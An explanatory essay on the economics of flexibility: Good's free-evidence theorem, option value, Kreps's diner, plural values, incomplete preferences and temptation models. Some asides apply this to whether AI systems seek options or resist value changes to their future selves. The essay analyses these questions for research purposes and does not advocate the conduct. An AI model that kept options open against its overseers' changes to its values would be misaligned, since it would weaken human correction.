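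The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a short proof that free evidence never lowers expected utility. It runs as follows:

1. An agent has to choose an act j. It can first perform a free experiment, which will have one of several results k.
2. Let f(j, k) be the probability of result k times the expected utility of act j given that result.
3. If the agent acts now, it must use the same act whatever the result would have been. It gets the largest total, max Σₖ f(j, k), over the acts j.
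4. If it performs the experiment first, it can pick the best act for each result. It gets Σₖ max f(j, k).
5. The second amount can't be smaller, because the agent could still use the same act for every result. It is larger if no single act is best for all of them.

Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the idea before Good did, in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell shows that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

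We can apply Good's theorem to Kreps's diner by treating her future craving as the unknown fact. The value of flexibility is then the value of free information about her tastes. This works only if she already wants her future craving satisfied, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who expects to crave a cigarette but hopes not to smoke it might prefer a smaller menu.

Brian Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* extends the theorem to vaguer kinds of learning, including cases where the agent can't put what it learned into words. The main requirement is that the agent regard the coming change in its beliefs as learning, which means, among other things, that its present probabilities must be the average of the ones it expects to have later. If p is the probability that the diner will crave chicken, the best she can do without learning more is the larger of p and 1 − p. Graphed against p, this is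 a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5. Because of this shape, when learning moves her to different points on the V, their average height can't be below the height where she started.

This explains why the weaker hunch was useless. It moves the diner from p = 0.1 to about 0.03 or 0.31, both on the same straight arm of the V, so their average is exactly where she began. The better hunch moves her to about 0.01 or 0.68, on different arms. The graph also shows that certainty about her craving is worth most, 0.5, when the two cravings are equally likely.

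According to Skyrms, the original proof also assumes that the experiment leaves the options as they were. Lighting a match to check that it's dry fails this condition because it uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that it will respond correctly to the evidence and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a parasite to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes has no reason to want the observation. Similarly, if an AI system expects someone to change its values and doesn't regard the new values as any more accurate, the theorem gives it no reason to keep options open for its altered self.

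Good's theorem also depends on how the agent makes choices. It fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what the act would indicate about the world. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to also take a second box containing $1,000. As Skyrms explains, an evidential agent would presumably refuse a free look inside the closed box, because it would then take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that, under the plausible existing theories of choice for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, the theorem also doesn't carry over to these agents, whom no single set of probabilities or utilities captures.

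### Building now or waiting a year

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry developed the idea of quasi-option value, which applies the value of flexibility to irreversible decisions. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. For example, if a developer paves over a wilderness and people later discover that they value it, they can no longer preserve it.

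Suppose a factory costs £100 million to build and will turn out to be worth either £180 million or £60 million, with equal probability. Its average value is £120 million, so a company that builds now expects a profit of £20 million. If the company can wait a year and learn the factory's value first, it will build only if that value is £180 million. Ignoring interest, waiting gives it a half chance of an £80 million profit, or £40 million on average. That is £20 million more than it would expect from building now, even though building now is profitable on average.

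The extra £20 million comes entirely from the bad case, which has a 50% chance of happening and in which waiting saves the company from a £40 million loss. Raising the good value from £180 million to £280 million would make the factory far more attractive but add nothing to the value of flexibility, because the company would build in the good case anyway. If the company expected to learn nothing during the year, it would gain nothing by waiting. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive, and apply this to delaying irreversible investment and holding assets that are easy to sell.

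Now suppose that waiting costs the company £15 million. Waiting is then worth £25 million with the information and £5 million without it, so the quasi-option value is still £20 million. But a company that couldn't learn anything would have built at once and expected £20 million, so the chance to learn is worth only £5 million to it overall. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that these two quantities are distinct, though the value of information in the whole decision sets a bound on the option value. Some of his conclusions change when the company can choose how much to develop, not just whether to develop.

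In the factory example, the company learns just by waiting. Hanemann's earlier note, *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), points out that Arrow and Fisher likewise assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. When people learn by acting, the argument for delay is weaker. If the company could find out the factory's value only by building part of it, a year of waiting would teach it nothing. The same is true of a diner who can discover whether she likes chicken only by eating it, and perhaps of an agent that can clarify its values only by acting on them. Keeping every option open could stop such an agent from learning what it values.

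The uncertainty about benefits in these models can be about the world or about what people will want. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that uncertainty about future preferences can be a strong reason for conservation. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty has the same effect as discounting future benefits at a lower rate.

### Saving for unknown tastes

*Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2014) extends Kreps's approach from a single choice, such as a diner's choice of meal, to an endless series of choices. Each choice gives the agent something to consume now and a menu for the next period. For someone with a monthly income, money left unspent this month enlarges next month's menu, so saving is a way of keeping options open.

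In a 2010 version of the paper, Krishna and Sadowski express the agent's values as Bellman equations, which define the value of a menu in terms of the value of later menus. When the probabilities of the tastes are the same in every period, the equation has the form

V(A) = Σₛ p(s) max [u(c, s) + δV(B)].

Here each item on menu A pairs consumption c now with menu B next, and δ is the discount factor. The agent learns its current taste s, then decides how much to consume and how much choice to leave for later. In the 2014 version, the probabilities can also change with an observable state of the world, such as the state of the economy. Krishna and Sadowski prove that the agent's choices identify both its discount factor and the process by which its beliefs about future tastes evolve. By their definition, an agent has a greater preference for flexibility when its beliefs about those tastes are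 more spread out.

Suppose someone has £80 to spend over a weekend. On Saturday morning, she will learn which day matters more to her, and each is equally likely. That day has a weight of 3/4 and the other has a weight of 1/4. Her utility is the weighted sum of the natural logarithms of what she spends on the two days. With cash, she spends £60 on the day that matters more and £20 on the other. A voucher that she must spend half on Saturday and half on Sunday would have to be worth about £91 to be as good as the cash. If the weights were 9/10 and 1/10, it would have to be worth about £116. In both cases the average weight of each day is 1/2, so if she couldn't learn which day mattered more before spending, she would be just as happy with an £80 voucher as with the cash.

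In the asset-price model in *Preferences with Taste Shock Representations* (Sadowski, 2016), an asset that people can't always trade sells for less when they are more uncertain about how much they will dislike risk in the future. *Randomly Evolving Tastes and Delayed Commitment* (2016) connects the desire to delay commitment with how closely a person's tastes are correlated over time. If a person's tastes never change and they already know them, they have nothing to learn about them by waiting.

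Uncertain tastes can make an agent pay to keep its resources liquid without making it accumulate more of them. With logarithmic utility, the weekend spender would set aside the same amount on Friday whether she had to keep it as cash or as a voucher, because cash adds the same amount of utility at every level of savings. With other utility functions, she might save more or less with cash than with a voucher.

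### How many options will an agent buy?

For an agent that averages over its possible tastes, an option's marginal value can't rise as the menu grows. Under each taste, a new item adds only the amount by which it beats the best item already on the menu, and a longer menu can't make that best item worse. This doesn't hold for every agent with a preference for flexibility. The diner who cared only about being certain to get what she craved valued steak more once chicken was on the menu.

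How fast the returns fall depends on how good the new options might be. Suppose each option's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent sees all the values before it chooses. The chance that n options are all worth less than x is xⁿ, so the expected value of the best one is the area under 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is n/(n + 1).

| Options | Value of the menu | Gain from the last option | Value of flexibility |
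|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/20 | 3/10 |

An agent that had to choose without seeing the values would get 1/2 on average from any of these menus. If it sees the values first, the nth option adds 1/(n(n + 1)) on average, which eventually falls below any fixed price. If each option costs 0.01, the agent buys nine, because the ninth adds 1/90 and the tenth would add only 1/110. Even if options cost a hundredth as much, it stops at ninety-nine. It would stop sooner if we also counted the effort of comparing options.

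The agent buys more options when one could turn out to be extremely good. If the values still average 1/2 but follow an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit, the nth option adds 1/(2n), and at a price of 0.01 the agent buys about fifty. But as long as the average value is finite, the gain from one more independent draw shrinks towards zero, so at a fixed price the agent eventually stops buying.

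If the price of each new option keeps falling, an agent may keep buying options indefinitely. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, the first option costs 0.1, and each later one costs half as much as the one before. Every option then adds more than it costs, so the agent never has a reason to stop, although it will never spend more than 0.2 in total.

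## Do several values held at once have the same effect as uncertainty?

Kreps's diner wants a second dish on the menu because she will find out what she craves before she orders. Someone who holds several values may have nothing left to find out. Suppose Nora cares about enjoying her dinner and about her health, and knows exactly how the dishes compare on both. On a scale from 0 to 1, steak scores 1 for enjoyment and 0 for health, and salad scores the reverse. She gives enjoyment a weight of 0.9 and health 0.1.

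Nora's numbers are the same as those of Kreps's diner, with weights where the diner has probabilities. But Nora will order the steak, which is worth 0.9 to her, whether or not the menu also has salad, so she would pay nothing to add it. Write wᵢ for the weight (or probability) of value i, and uᵢ(a) for the score of item a on that value. The two of them value a menu as follows:

Nora: max Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(a)

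Kreps's diner: Σᵢ wᵢ max uᵢ(a)

With two dishes on the menu, Nora's formula gives 0.9 and the diner's gives 1. The diner's formula takes the maximum inside the sum, which pairs each taste with the dish that suits it best. This makes sense for the diner, who will have only one of the tastes on the night and can order accordingly. Both of Nora's values apply to the same dinner, so one dish has to satisfy both.

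### Three ways to combine two values

A weighted sum is only one way to combine values. Under a lexical order, Nora would compare dishes by health and use enjoyment only to break ties. Under maximin, she would judge each dish by the lower of its two scores. Suppose the restaurant also serves fish, which scores 0.6 for both enjoyment and health.

| Rule | Steak | Fish | Salad | Nora orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
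| Weighted sum (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Steak |
| Lexical order, health first | Third | Second | First | Salad |
| Maximin | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Fish |

The rules disagree about what she should eat, but under each of them she would be just as happy with a menu that had only the dish she orders. Each rule gives her a complete and transitive ranking of dishes. When an agent knows its ranking, a menu is worth as much to it as the best item on the menu, however many values the ranking combines.

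This argument requires Nora's ranking to be fixed, meaning that she will use the same one when she orders and that it doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. The items must also be fully described, so that their descriptions include everything she cares about.

The second condition matters for a different reading of Kreps's theorem. Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, interpret his states as points of view that one person can hold at the same time. An extra dish then improves a menu if it is better than everything else on it from at least one point of view. Nora might value a menu this way, and her ranking would satisfy Kreps's axioms even though she expects to learn nothing. Nehring and Puppe suggest that someone might do so because people can enjoy the fantasy of doing many things while knowing that they won't do them. But if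 Nora likes to imagine ordering the salad while she eats her steak, then "steak" doesn't fully describe what she gets. She is choosing between steak with a daydream and steak without one, and she can rank those like any other items.

Nehring and Puppe also look for a way to tell legitimate points of view from probable tastes. They argue that if it is reasonable to rank steak above salad and also reasonable to rank salad above steak, then it should be reasonable to rank them equally. Probable tastes needn't work like this, because a diner may be sure that she will have a definite favourite without knowing which. Nehring and Puppe call a set of preferences "closed under compromise" if it includes all the blends of its members.

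A ranking of menus can come from a set of preferences closed under compromise exactly when it passes a test that an observer could run: if removing either of two items alone leaves a menu just as good, then removing both does too. (The test doesn't apply to items that are equally good from every point of view.) Suppose that on any given night a diner will find two of three dishes equally good and the third worse. Any two dishes are then as good to her as all three, but one dish alone is worse, so she fails the test. Nehring and Puppe prove that a ranking also passes whenever it can come from tastes without ties, so someone who is simply unsure which strict order of dishes she will have on Friday passes too. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that an agent has plural values of this kind, although failing it rules them out.

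### Dinner on two nights

Plural values can seem to make flexibility valuable when the agent will choose more than once. Suppose Nora is booking one restaurant for both Friday and Saturday. She will be satisfied on enjoyment if she has steak at least once, and on health if she has salad at least once, with the same weights as before. A steakhouse is worth 0.9 to her, a salad bar is worth 0.1, and a restaurant with both dishes is worth 1, because she can have steak one night and salad the other. Adding salad to the steakhouse menu is therefore worth 0.1 to her, just as adding chicken is worth something to Kreps's diner, even though Nora has no uncertainty.

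The best-item rule seems to fail here only because a dish is no longer a full description of the outcome. Nora will end up with a sequence of two meals, and she can rank the sequences:

| Friday and Saturday | Value |
|---|---|
| Steak, steak | 0.9 |
| Steak, salad | 1 |
| Salad, steak | 1 |
| Salad, salad | 0.1 |

The steakhouse offers only the first sequence and the salad bar only the last. The restaurant with both dishes offers all four, including two that neither of the others offers. Under the rule, its value is that of its best sequence. If we combined only the sequences from the steakhouse and the salad bar, Nora could choose between steak twice and salad twice, and that choice would be worth 0.9.

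Nora would accept a fixed booking for steak on Friday and salad on Saturday in place of the full menu, since it gives her everything she wants, whereas Kreps's diner would pay to keep her choice open each night. The two also differ in how many dishes they would pay to have on the menu. Suppose three dishes each satisfy a different value, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With two dinners to plan, Nora wants the first two dishes and gains nothing from the third, because she has no dinner left for it. If the weights were instead probabilities of cravings, a diner who will eat only one dinner would still pay 0.1 to have the third dish on the menu.

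Nora does give something up to gain an option, so she is option-seeking in the strict sense. An AI system with several jobs could behave similarly. A household robot that has to cook and clean needs both a stove and a mop, however certain it is about the importance of each job. But it would also need several tools for a single complicated goal, such as building a table. The extra tool is useful because the robot can use more than one, and a fixed ranking of completed plans is enough to explain why it would give something up to have both.

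### Tossing a coin between opposed values

Maximin produces another apparent exception. Suppose Nora uses it for a single dinner at a restaurant that has steak and salad but no fish. Each dish scores 0 on one of her values, so each is worth 0 to her. If she tosses a coin to decide between them, her expected score is 1/2 for enjoyment and 1/2 for health, so the lower of the two is 1/2. A menu with both dishes is therefore better for her than a menu with only one, although she learns nothing about her values.

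This time, she is effectively choosing between lotteries. If she orders steak with probability p, her expected scores are p for enjoyment and 1 − p for health, and she judges the lottery by whichever is smaller. This gives a complete ranking of lotteries, with the even coin toss at the top. A restaurant whose only menu item is "steak or salad, decided by the chef's coin" would be worth as much to her as one where she could choose either dish, because she values the second dish only for making the lottery possible.

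The extremely pessimistic agent in Gorno and Natenzon's theorem also looks at the worst case, but it learns its taste before choosing. If it might care only about enjoyment or only about health, it would order steak in the first case and salad in the second, and get 1 either way. The same two dishes therefore have three different values.

| How the agent chooses | Steak only | Salad only | Both dishes |
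|---|---|---|---|
| Holds both values, can't randomise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds both values, can toss a coin | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Learns which value applies, then orders | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nora's gain from the coin also depends on when she applies maximin. If she applies it after the toss, the lower score is 0 for either dish, so the average of the lower scores is also 0. To benefit, she has to judge the lottery before the toss and then stick to the result. Once the coin has landed on steak, the steak is worth 0 by the same rule and another toss is worth 1/2. If she applied the rule afresh each time, she would keep tossing and never eat.

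A good compromise removes the reason for tossing a coin. If the restaurant adds fish, Nora can get 0.6 on both values for certain, which is better than tossing the coin. Under maximin, she would then lose nothing by giving up both the steak and the salad.

### When no rule combines the values

So far, Nora has always had some rule for combining her values, but she might not have one. She may be sure that fish is better than a dish that is both less enjoyable and less healthy, but have no view on whether steak is better than salad. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that values can be incommensurable in this way and that a rational agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility. It proposes that developers could design tool-like AI systems with locally coherent preferences that no utility function represents. The best-item rule assumes a complete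 ranking, so it might not apply to such systems.

One simple approach is to accept a comparison only when all the values agree on it. *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice* (Kraus and Sagi, 1999) uses a theorem showing that this covers a wide class of incomplete preferences. If an incomplete ranking of lotteries satisfies standard continuity and independence conditions, there is a set of utility functions such that the agent ranks lottery q at least as high as lottery p exactly when q has at least as much expected utility as p under every function in the set.

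Under this unanimity rule, Nora should accept free options. If a steakhouse adds salad to its menu at no cost to her, the best available score for enjoyment stays at 1, because she can still order the steak, and the best available score for health rises from 0 to 1.

Now suppose that adding the salad would lower her eventual score on both values by 0.05, perhaps because the restaurant is further away. The best available score for enjoyment falls from 1 to 0.95, while the best for health rises from 0 to 0.95. Adding the salad is now better for health but worse for enjoyment, so unanimity doesn't require her to add it or to refuse it. The same is true for any loss between 0 and 1, however small, because the salad adds nothing to her enjoyment. Nehring and Puppe's theory has a related limit by design, since it only compares menus with their own subsets. It describes when extra options are valuable,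 but not what an agent would give up to get them. Unanimity about free options therefore isn't enough to establish option-seeking in the strict sense.

How whole menus compare also depends on whether we look for agreement among preferences before or after picking the best items. In Foster (2010), *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, one menu offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if, under every one of the agent's possible preferences, its best item is at least as good as the other menu's best item. By this standard, a menu with steak and salad beats a menu with only fish, since steak is more enjoyable than fish and salad is healthier. Foster's *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010) shows that the relation can rank menus even when the preferences strongly disagree.

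But if Nora still holds both values when she orders, neither steak nor salad is better than fish on both. If she weights the values equally, fish scores 0.6 and the other two score 0.5 each. Foster's relation suits the situation he describes, in which an agent doesn't yet know which of its preferences it will have when it chooses. He also discusses an alternative from Amartya Sen, which compares menus using only the comparisons between items on which all the preferences agree. This usually leaves more menus unranked, but it is closer to Nora's position because it doesn't judge a menu by the best dinner for each value separately.

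### Leaving options open when in doubt

An agent with an incomplete ranking still has to act when its values disagree. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, study an agent that follows the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." The agent's choices between menus form a complete ranking, while a second, possibly incomplete ranking contains only the preferences it is sure about. They find that, under independence and continuity, even the slightest indecisiveness means the agent must have a preference for flexibility across all menus. It can't, for example, defer in a few hard cases and still prefer smaller menus elsewhere for the sake of self-control.

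This is a strong result, but it assumes a deferral rule under which the agent already favours options whenever it is unsure. The theorem shows how widely that rule applies once the agent's choices have to be consistent. It doesn't show that an undecided agent must adopt the rule, so it doesn't show that plural values alone produce option-seeking. An agent that followed "when in doubt, stay where you are" would be equally undecided and might seek no options. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert's agent also has something like a fixed objective over menus, as Kreps's does, because its choices between menus form a complete ranking.

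Arlegi and Nieto (2001), in *Incomplete preferences and the preference for flexibility*, represent an agent's vague tastes as a preference over items that may be incomplete and even intransitive. In their approach, adding an item improves a menu unless the menu already has something definitely better. If Nora can't rank steak and salad, she prefers a menu with both to a menu with only one, but she is indifferent to adding a dish that is clearly worse than the steak.

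Whether she should value having both dishes depends on why she can't rank them. Sen distinguished tentative incompleteness, where more thought or information may settle the comparison, from assertive incompleteness, where the right answer is that the two items can't be ranked. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) builds this distinction into a model of menus. If two items are tentatively incomparable, the agent prefers having both, because it expects to know which is better by the time it chooses. If they are assertively incomparable, it prefers having either one alone, because having both would only force it to make a painful choice. The paper's example is Sophie in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, who has to decide which of her two children will live and would presumably rather not have had the choice.

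In the second case, the agent would turn down even a free option. Nora's values agreed about the free salad on the assumption that she cares only about what she eats. If choosing between incomparable dishes is itself unpleasant, adding the salad has a downside even when it is free.

Arlegi and colleagues consider two forms of this aversion. A vegetarian may be unable to rank chicken and turkey but certain to order the vegetarian meal. Under the "instrumental" form, adding turkey to a menu that already has chicken and the vegetarian meal doesn't make the menu worse, because the vegetarian won't order either bird. Under the "intrinsic" form, any incomparable pair makes the menu worse, even if the agent would never choose either item. The instrumental form seems more plausible when the agent picks only one item, and the intrinsic form when the agent has to rank several, as a committee might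 do with job candidates.

Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper (2012), in *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment*, reach a similar conclusion about an agent that is unsure of its preferences and knows it will still be unsure when it has to choose. The agent ignores any option that is worse than another under all its possible preferences. It fears picking the one that turns out to be worst among the rest, so it prefers menus with fewer of these undominated options. An agent that averaged over its possible tastes would be indifferent to extra options if it learned nothing before choosing, but this agent would rather not have them, because it will not learn more before it chooses.

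If people dislike incomparable options but benefit from having a choice, an intermediate menu may be best for them. *Flexibility of choice versus reduction of ambiguity* considers a social planner who picks menus for people who can't compare all the alternatives. The best menu is a maximal set of options that are all comparable with one another. For Nora, this might mean several steaks of different quality and price, but no salad.

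### Staying consistent over time

Kraus and Sagi offer a different reason for an agent with incomplete preferences to value flexibility. At each date, their agent can rank only some of its options with certainty, but it chooses according to a complete ranking that fills in the gaps. It can't be sure how it will fill in the gaps at later dates, because unforeseen events may affect its tastes. Kraus and Sagi also require the agent to be consistent over time. If it is willing today to rule out an option in a future menu, it must not choose that option when the time comes.

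They prove that these requirements force the agent to value flexibility. A menu is worth more under each of the agent's current utility functions when it offers better results under the utility functions the agent might use later. If the agent can rank everything from the start, the theory reduces to the standard one, in which extra options have no value of their own. The agent doesn't need to attach probabilities to its possible future tastes.

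Kraus and Sagi find, in a model of consumption and investment, that agents are immune to manipulation only if they place a premium on flexibility. For example, suppose someone who may want either steak or salad on Friday values a steakhouse and a restaurant that serves both equally. A trader could get her to swap the restaurant that serves both for the steakhouse at no charge, then sell the salad back to her on Friday if she wants it.

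Having several values does not by itself produce option-seeking in this example, because Nora loses money only if she may want something different on Friday from what she would choose today. In Kraus and Sagi's model, the set of possible tastes can shrink over time but not grow, so the agent can discover some of its preferences later. Its incompleteness therefore has the same effect as the uncertainty of Kreps's diner. If Nora were certain to choose steak on Friday, even without being able to say why it was better than salad, the trader would have nothing to sell her.

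Kraus and Sagi cite a related finding by Clemens Puppe that if a preference for flexibility comes from an underlying ranking of individual items, that ranking must be incomplete or discontinuous. But not every incomplete or discontinuous ranking produces the preference. A lexical order that puts health before enjoyment can be discontinuous, because an arbitrarily small gain in health can outweigh a large loss of enjoyment. If Nora follows this order on a menu with a best dish, she still gains nothing from having the other dishes available.

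### Choice as a value in itself

An agent might also value having a choice for its own sake. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. Under the best-item rule, a society where engineering is the only job open to her has the same value as one where she picks it from a wide range of good jobs. Many people would say she has something valuable in the second society that she lacks in the first.

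Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, which ranks menus by their number of items, is one way to make this precise. Foster's proof of their theorem relies mainly on the axiom that adding the same item to two menus never changes their order. The axiom lets us swap items one at a time, so if all one-item menus offer equal freedom, all menus of the same size do too. It also means that if a second item adds freedom, a third or fourth must as well.

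Foster then weakens the axioms to see which ones produce the result. If adding a second item must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, there are two possible rankings: the counting rule, and one that ranks all menus equally. If adding the same item to two menus must preserve their order, but removing a shared item need not, the agent may also count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. An agent can therefore value choice without always wanting more of it, for example by being satisfied with three options and placing no value on a fourth.

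Foster concludes that the important axiom is the one that makes all one-item menus equal. Sen's example of hopping home challenges that same axiom. Foster also calls the counting rule profoundly arbitrary. Nehring and Puppe raise a related objection to the idea that more options are always strictly better. On this view, no item can ever make another superfluous, which they argue is incompatible with having committed preferences. A committed vegetarian would have to say that adding a steak to the menu increases her freedom, just as adding a second vegetarian dish does.

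The counting rule can also describe an agent with no interest in freedom. Foster discusses a 1995 proposal by the economist Kenneth Arrow to assign probabilities to an agent's possible utility functions and average the value of a menu's best item across them. When every ordering of the items is possible and equally likely, this method can rank menus by size. The agent that bought options with independent, uniformly distributed values also ranked menus by size, even though it cared only about the option it would finally choose.

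If Nora does care about choice itself, we can add it to her list of values. She might score a restaurant as the value of her best dish plus 0.02 for each dish on the menu, so even a dish she will never order adds 0.02. An outcome then includes the menu as well as the meal, and she has a fixed ranking of these combinations. Foster describes a second way to combine the two values, which counts one menu as better only if it has more options and its best option is better. Nora then can't rank a long menu of mediocre dishes against a short menu with an excellent steak.

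In either case, Nora's interest in options doesn't come from having several values. An agent that valued only freedom of choice would seek options more consistently than she does, and an agent with fifty values might not care about freedom of choice at all. To predict whether an AI system will seek options for this reason, we would need to know how much it values choice, rather than how many values it has.

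### When the balance between values shifts

Holding several values is most like Kreps's uncertainty when the relative weights of those values change. Suppose Nora doesn't know how she will weigh enjoyment against health on Friday. She is equally likely to give enjoyment 0.9 and health 0.1, or the reverse. She will know her weights by the time she orders dinner that day, and today she wants the dinner to suit whatever they turn out to be.

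Steak alone is worth 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other, or 0.5 on average, and the same is true of salad alone. With both dishes available, she can get 0.9 either way. Having a second dish is therefore worth 0.4. The general formula takes the best weighted sum for each possible set of weights and then averages over the weights:

v(A) = E[max Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(a)],

where E is the average over the weights she might have. This is the formula for Kreps's diner, with each set of weights as a possible taste.

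As with cravings, having salad as an option is worth nothing if the weights can't move far enough to change her order, for example if the weight on enjoyment will stay between 0.6 and 0.9. A change she can predict doesn't make flexibility valuable either. If she knows that enjoyment will matter more on Friday and health on Saturday, she can book steak for Friday and salad for Saturday in advance.

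An AI system could be in a similar position if it had several goals whose influence varied with its circumstances. Even if it knew exactly what its goals were, it might give something up to keep its options open, because it couldn't predict which goals would matter most when it had to act. It would still be uncertain about how it would rank outcomes in the future. Having several goals would explain why that ranking could change, but a system whose goals had constant weights would not have this reason to give anything up for flexibility.

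The agent also has to approve of the change. Suppose Nora now gives enjoyment a weight of 0.9 and is certain that the weights will reverse by Friday, but thinks the change is a mistake. If both dishes are on Friday's menu, she will order the salad, which is worth only 0.1 by her present weights. At a steakhouse she would order the steak, which is worth 0.9. She would therefore give up as much as 0.8 today to keep the salad off Friday's menu.

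## When does an agent prefer fewer options?

Nora wants salad taken off Friday's menu because she expects to order it and thinks that would be a mistake. Economists had studied people like her before Kreps wrote about flexibility. In 1955 Robert Strotz described someone who foresees that their tastes will change and therefore restricts what they can do later. Peter Hammond took up the subject in 1976. Kreps contrasted his own theory with this "changing tastes" literature, in which the present self tries to control a later one. The diner in his theory wants her later self to eat whatever she craves.

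The difference is which taste has authority, meaning which one determines how good the outcome is. Suppose a diner prefers steak today but has a 0.1 chance of preferring chicken by Friday, when she will order whichever dish she then prefers. A meal is worth 1 if it suits the taste that has authority, and 0 if it doesn't.

| Menu | Friday's taste has authority | Today's taste has authority |
|---|---|---|
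| Steak only | 0.9 | 1 |
| Chicken only | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0.9 |

If she judges the meals by Friday's taste, she is in the position of Kreps's diner and would pay 0.1 to add chicken to the steakhouse's menu. If she judges them by today's taste, steak is always the right meal, but she might order chicken. She would then pay 0.1 to take chicken off the menu, which violates Kreps's monotonicity axiom. The probabilities and her orders from the full menu are the same in both cases, but her ranking of the menus reverses.

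She might also be unsure how far to trust a new taste. Suppose that if she comes to prefer chicken, there is a probability a that the new taste is the one she should follow. The steakhouse is then worth 1 − 0.1a and the full menu is worth 0.9 + 0.1a, so she would pay to add chicken to the menu if a is above 1/2 and to remove it if a is below 1/2. A more likely change in taste increases the amount she would pay but doesn't move this threshold.

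### Paying to remove a dish you would never order

In Strotz's model, a smaller menu helps only if the agent would otherwise choose the wrong item. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) describe a person who can benefit from a smaller menu even if she would choose the right item from the larger one. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian lunch, but at lunchtime she craves a hamburger. She may resist, but resisting is unpleasant, so she would rather eat somewhere that doesn't serve hamburgers.

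Let u(x) be how good an item is by her morning ranking, and v(x) how tempting it is at lunchtime. Gul and Pesendorfer value a menu A as

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y both range over the items in A. She orders the item with the highest sum of u and v. If a different item is the most tempting one on the menu, she pays a cost of self-control equal to the gap in temptation between the two. Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a v of 1. The hamburger has a u of 4, and its v is 4 when her craving is mild and 9 when it is strong.

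| Menu | Mild craving | Strong craving |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | 10 | 10 |
| Hamburger only | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 7, and she orders the vegetarian dish | 4, and she orders the hamburger |

If her craving for a hamburger is mild, she would pay 3 to eat at a vegetarian restaurant instead of one with a full menu, even though she would eat the same meal at both. If the craving is strong, she gives in and eats the hamburger, so the full menu is no better for her than a hamburger stand.

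The axiom behind the formula is set betweenness. If A is at least as good as B, then the combined menu lies between them:

if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

Gul and Pesendorfer justify this by assuming that an item she doesn't choose can't help her, and that only the most tempting item on a menu can hurt her. They prove that a ranking of menus of lotteries has the form above exactly when it is complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfies both set betweenness and the independence condition that Dekel and his coauthors used.

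Their proof also shows how an observer could recover both rankings. One-item menus reveal u because they contain nothing else to tempt the diner. To find v, the observer takes a two-dish menu on which the diner resists the more tempting dish, and varies that dish slightly. She still doesn't order it, so any change in the menu's value must come from the temptation. Two-item menus are enough because every finite menu is as good as one with only the item she would order and the item that tempts her most.

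Kreps's diner violates set betweenness because she ranks steak and chicken together above either dish alone. Only an agent with one settled ranking can satisfy both set betweenness and monotonicity. If A is at least as good as B, set betweenness makes A at least as good as A ∪ B, and monotonicity makes A ∪ B at least as good as A. A and A ∪ B are therefore equally good, which is Kreps's condition for the best-item rule. An agent that both fears temptation and expects to learn about its tastes needs a richer model than one based on either set betweenness or monotonicity.

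If self-control is too difficult to exercise, the agent always chooses the most tempting item, and Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts the same behaviour as Strotz's. The models still differ on who benefits from a smaller menu. In Strotz's model, two selves disagree, so removing an option may help one and harm the other, and isn't clearly an improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner is a single person whose preferences never change, and she is clearly better off without the temptation. Because the behaviour is the same in both models, we can't use it to determine which self has authority.

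Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that set betweenness also excludes some familiar kinds of temptation. Suppose a dieter will crave either cake or crisps, with equal probability, and will give in if that snack is available. Salad is worth 1 to her and either snack is worth 0. A menu of salad and cake is worth 1/2, as is a menu of salad and crisps, but a menu with all three is worth 0. The combined menu is therefore worse than either of the smaller ones, which set betweenness rules out. For Kreps's diner, the same kind of uncertainty about future wants can make the combined menu better than either.

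The menu a person prefers can therefore depend on what they are worried about. The lecture slides *Dynamic choice* compare three restaurants. One serves pizza, pasta and salad, another serves only pizza and pasta, and the last serves only salad. Someone unsure of their tastes might pick the restaurant with everything, and someone afraid of ordering pizza might pick the one with only salad. Someone who intends to eat pizza and doesn't want to regret it might prefer the restaurant with no salad.

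### The effort of choosing

An agent may also dislike a long menu because choosing from it takes work. In 2013, the economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a theory of this "thinking aversion" in which a menu is worth the value of its contents minus the expected cost of thinking about them.

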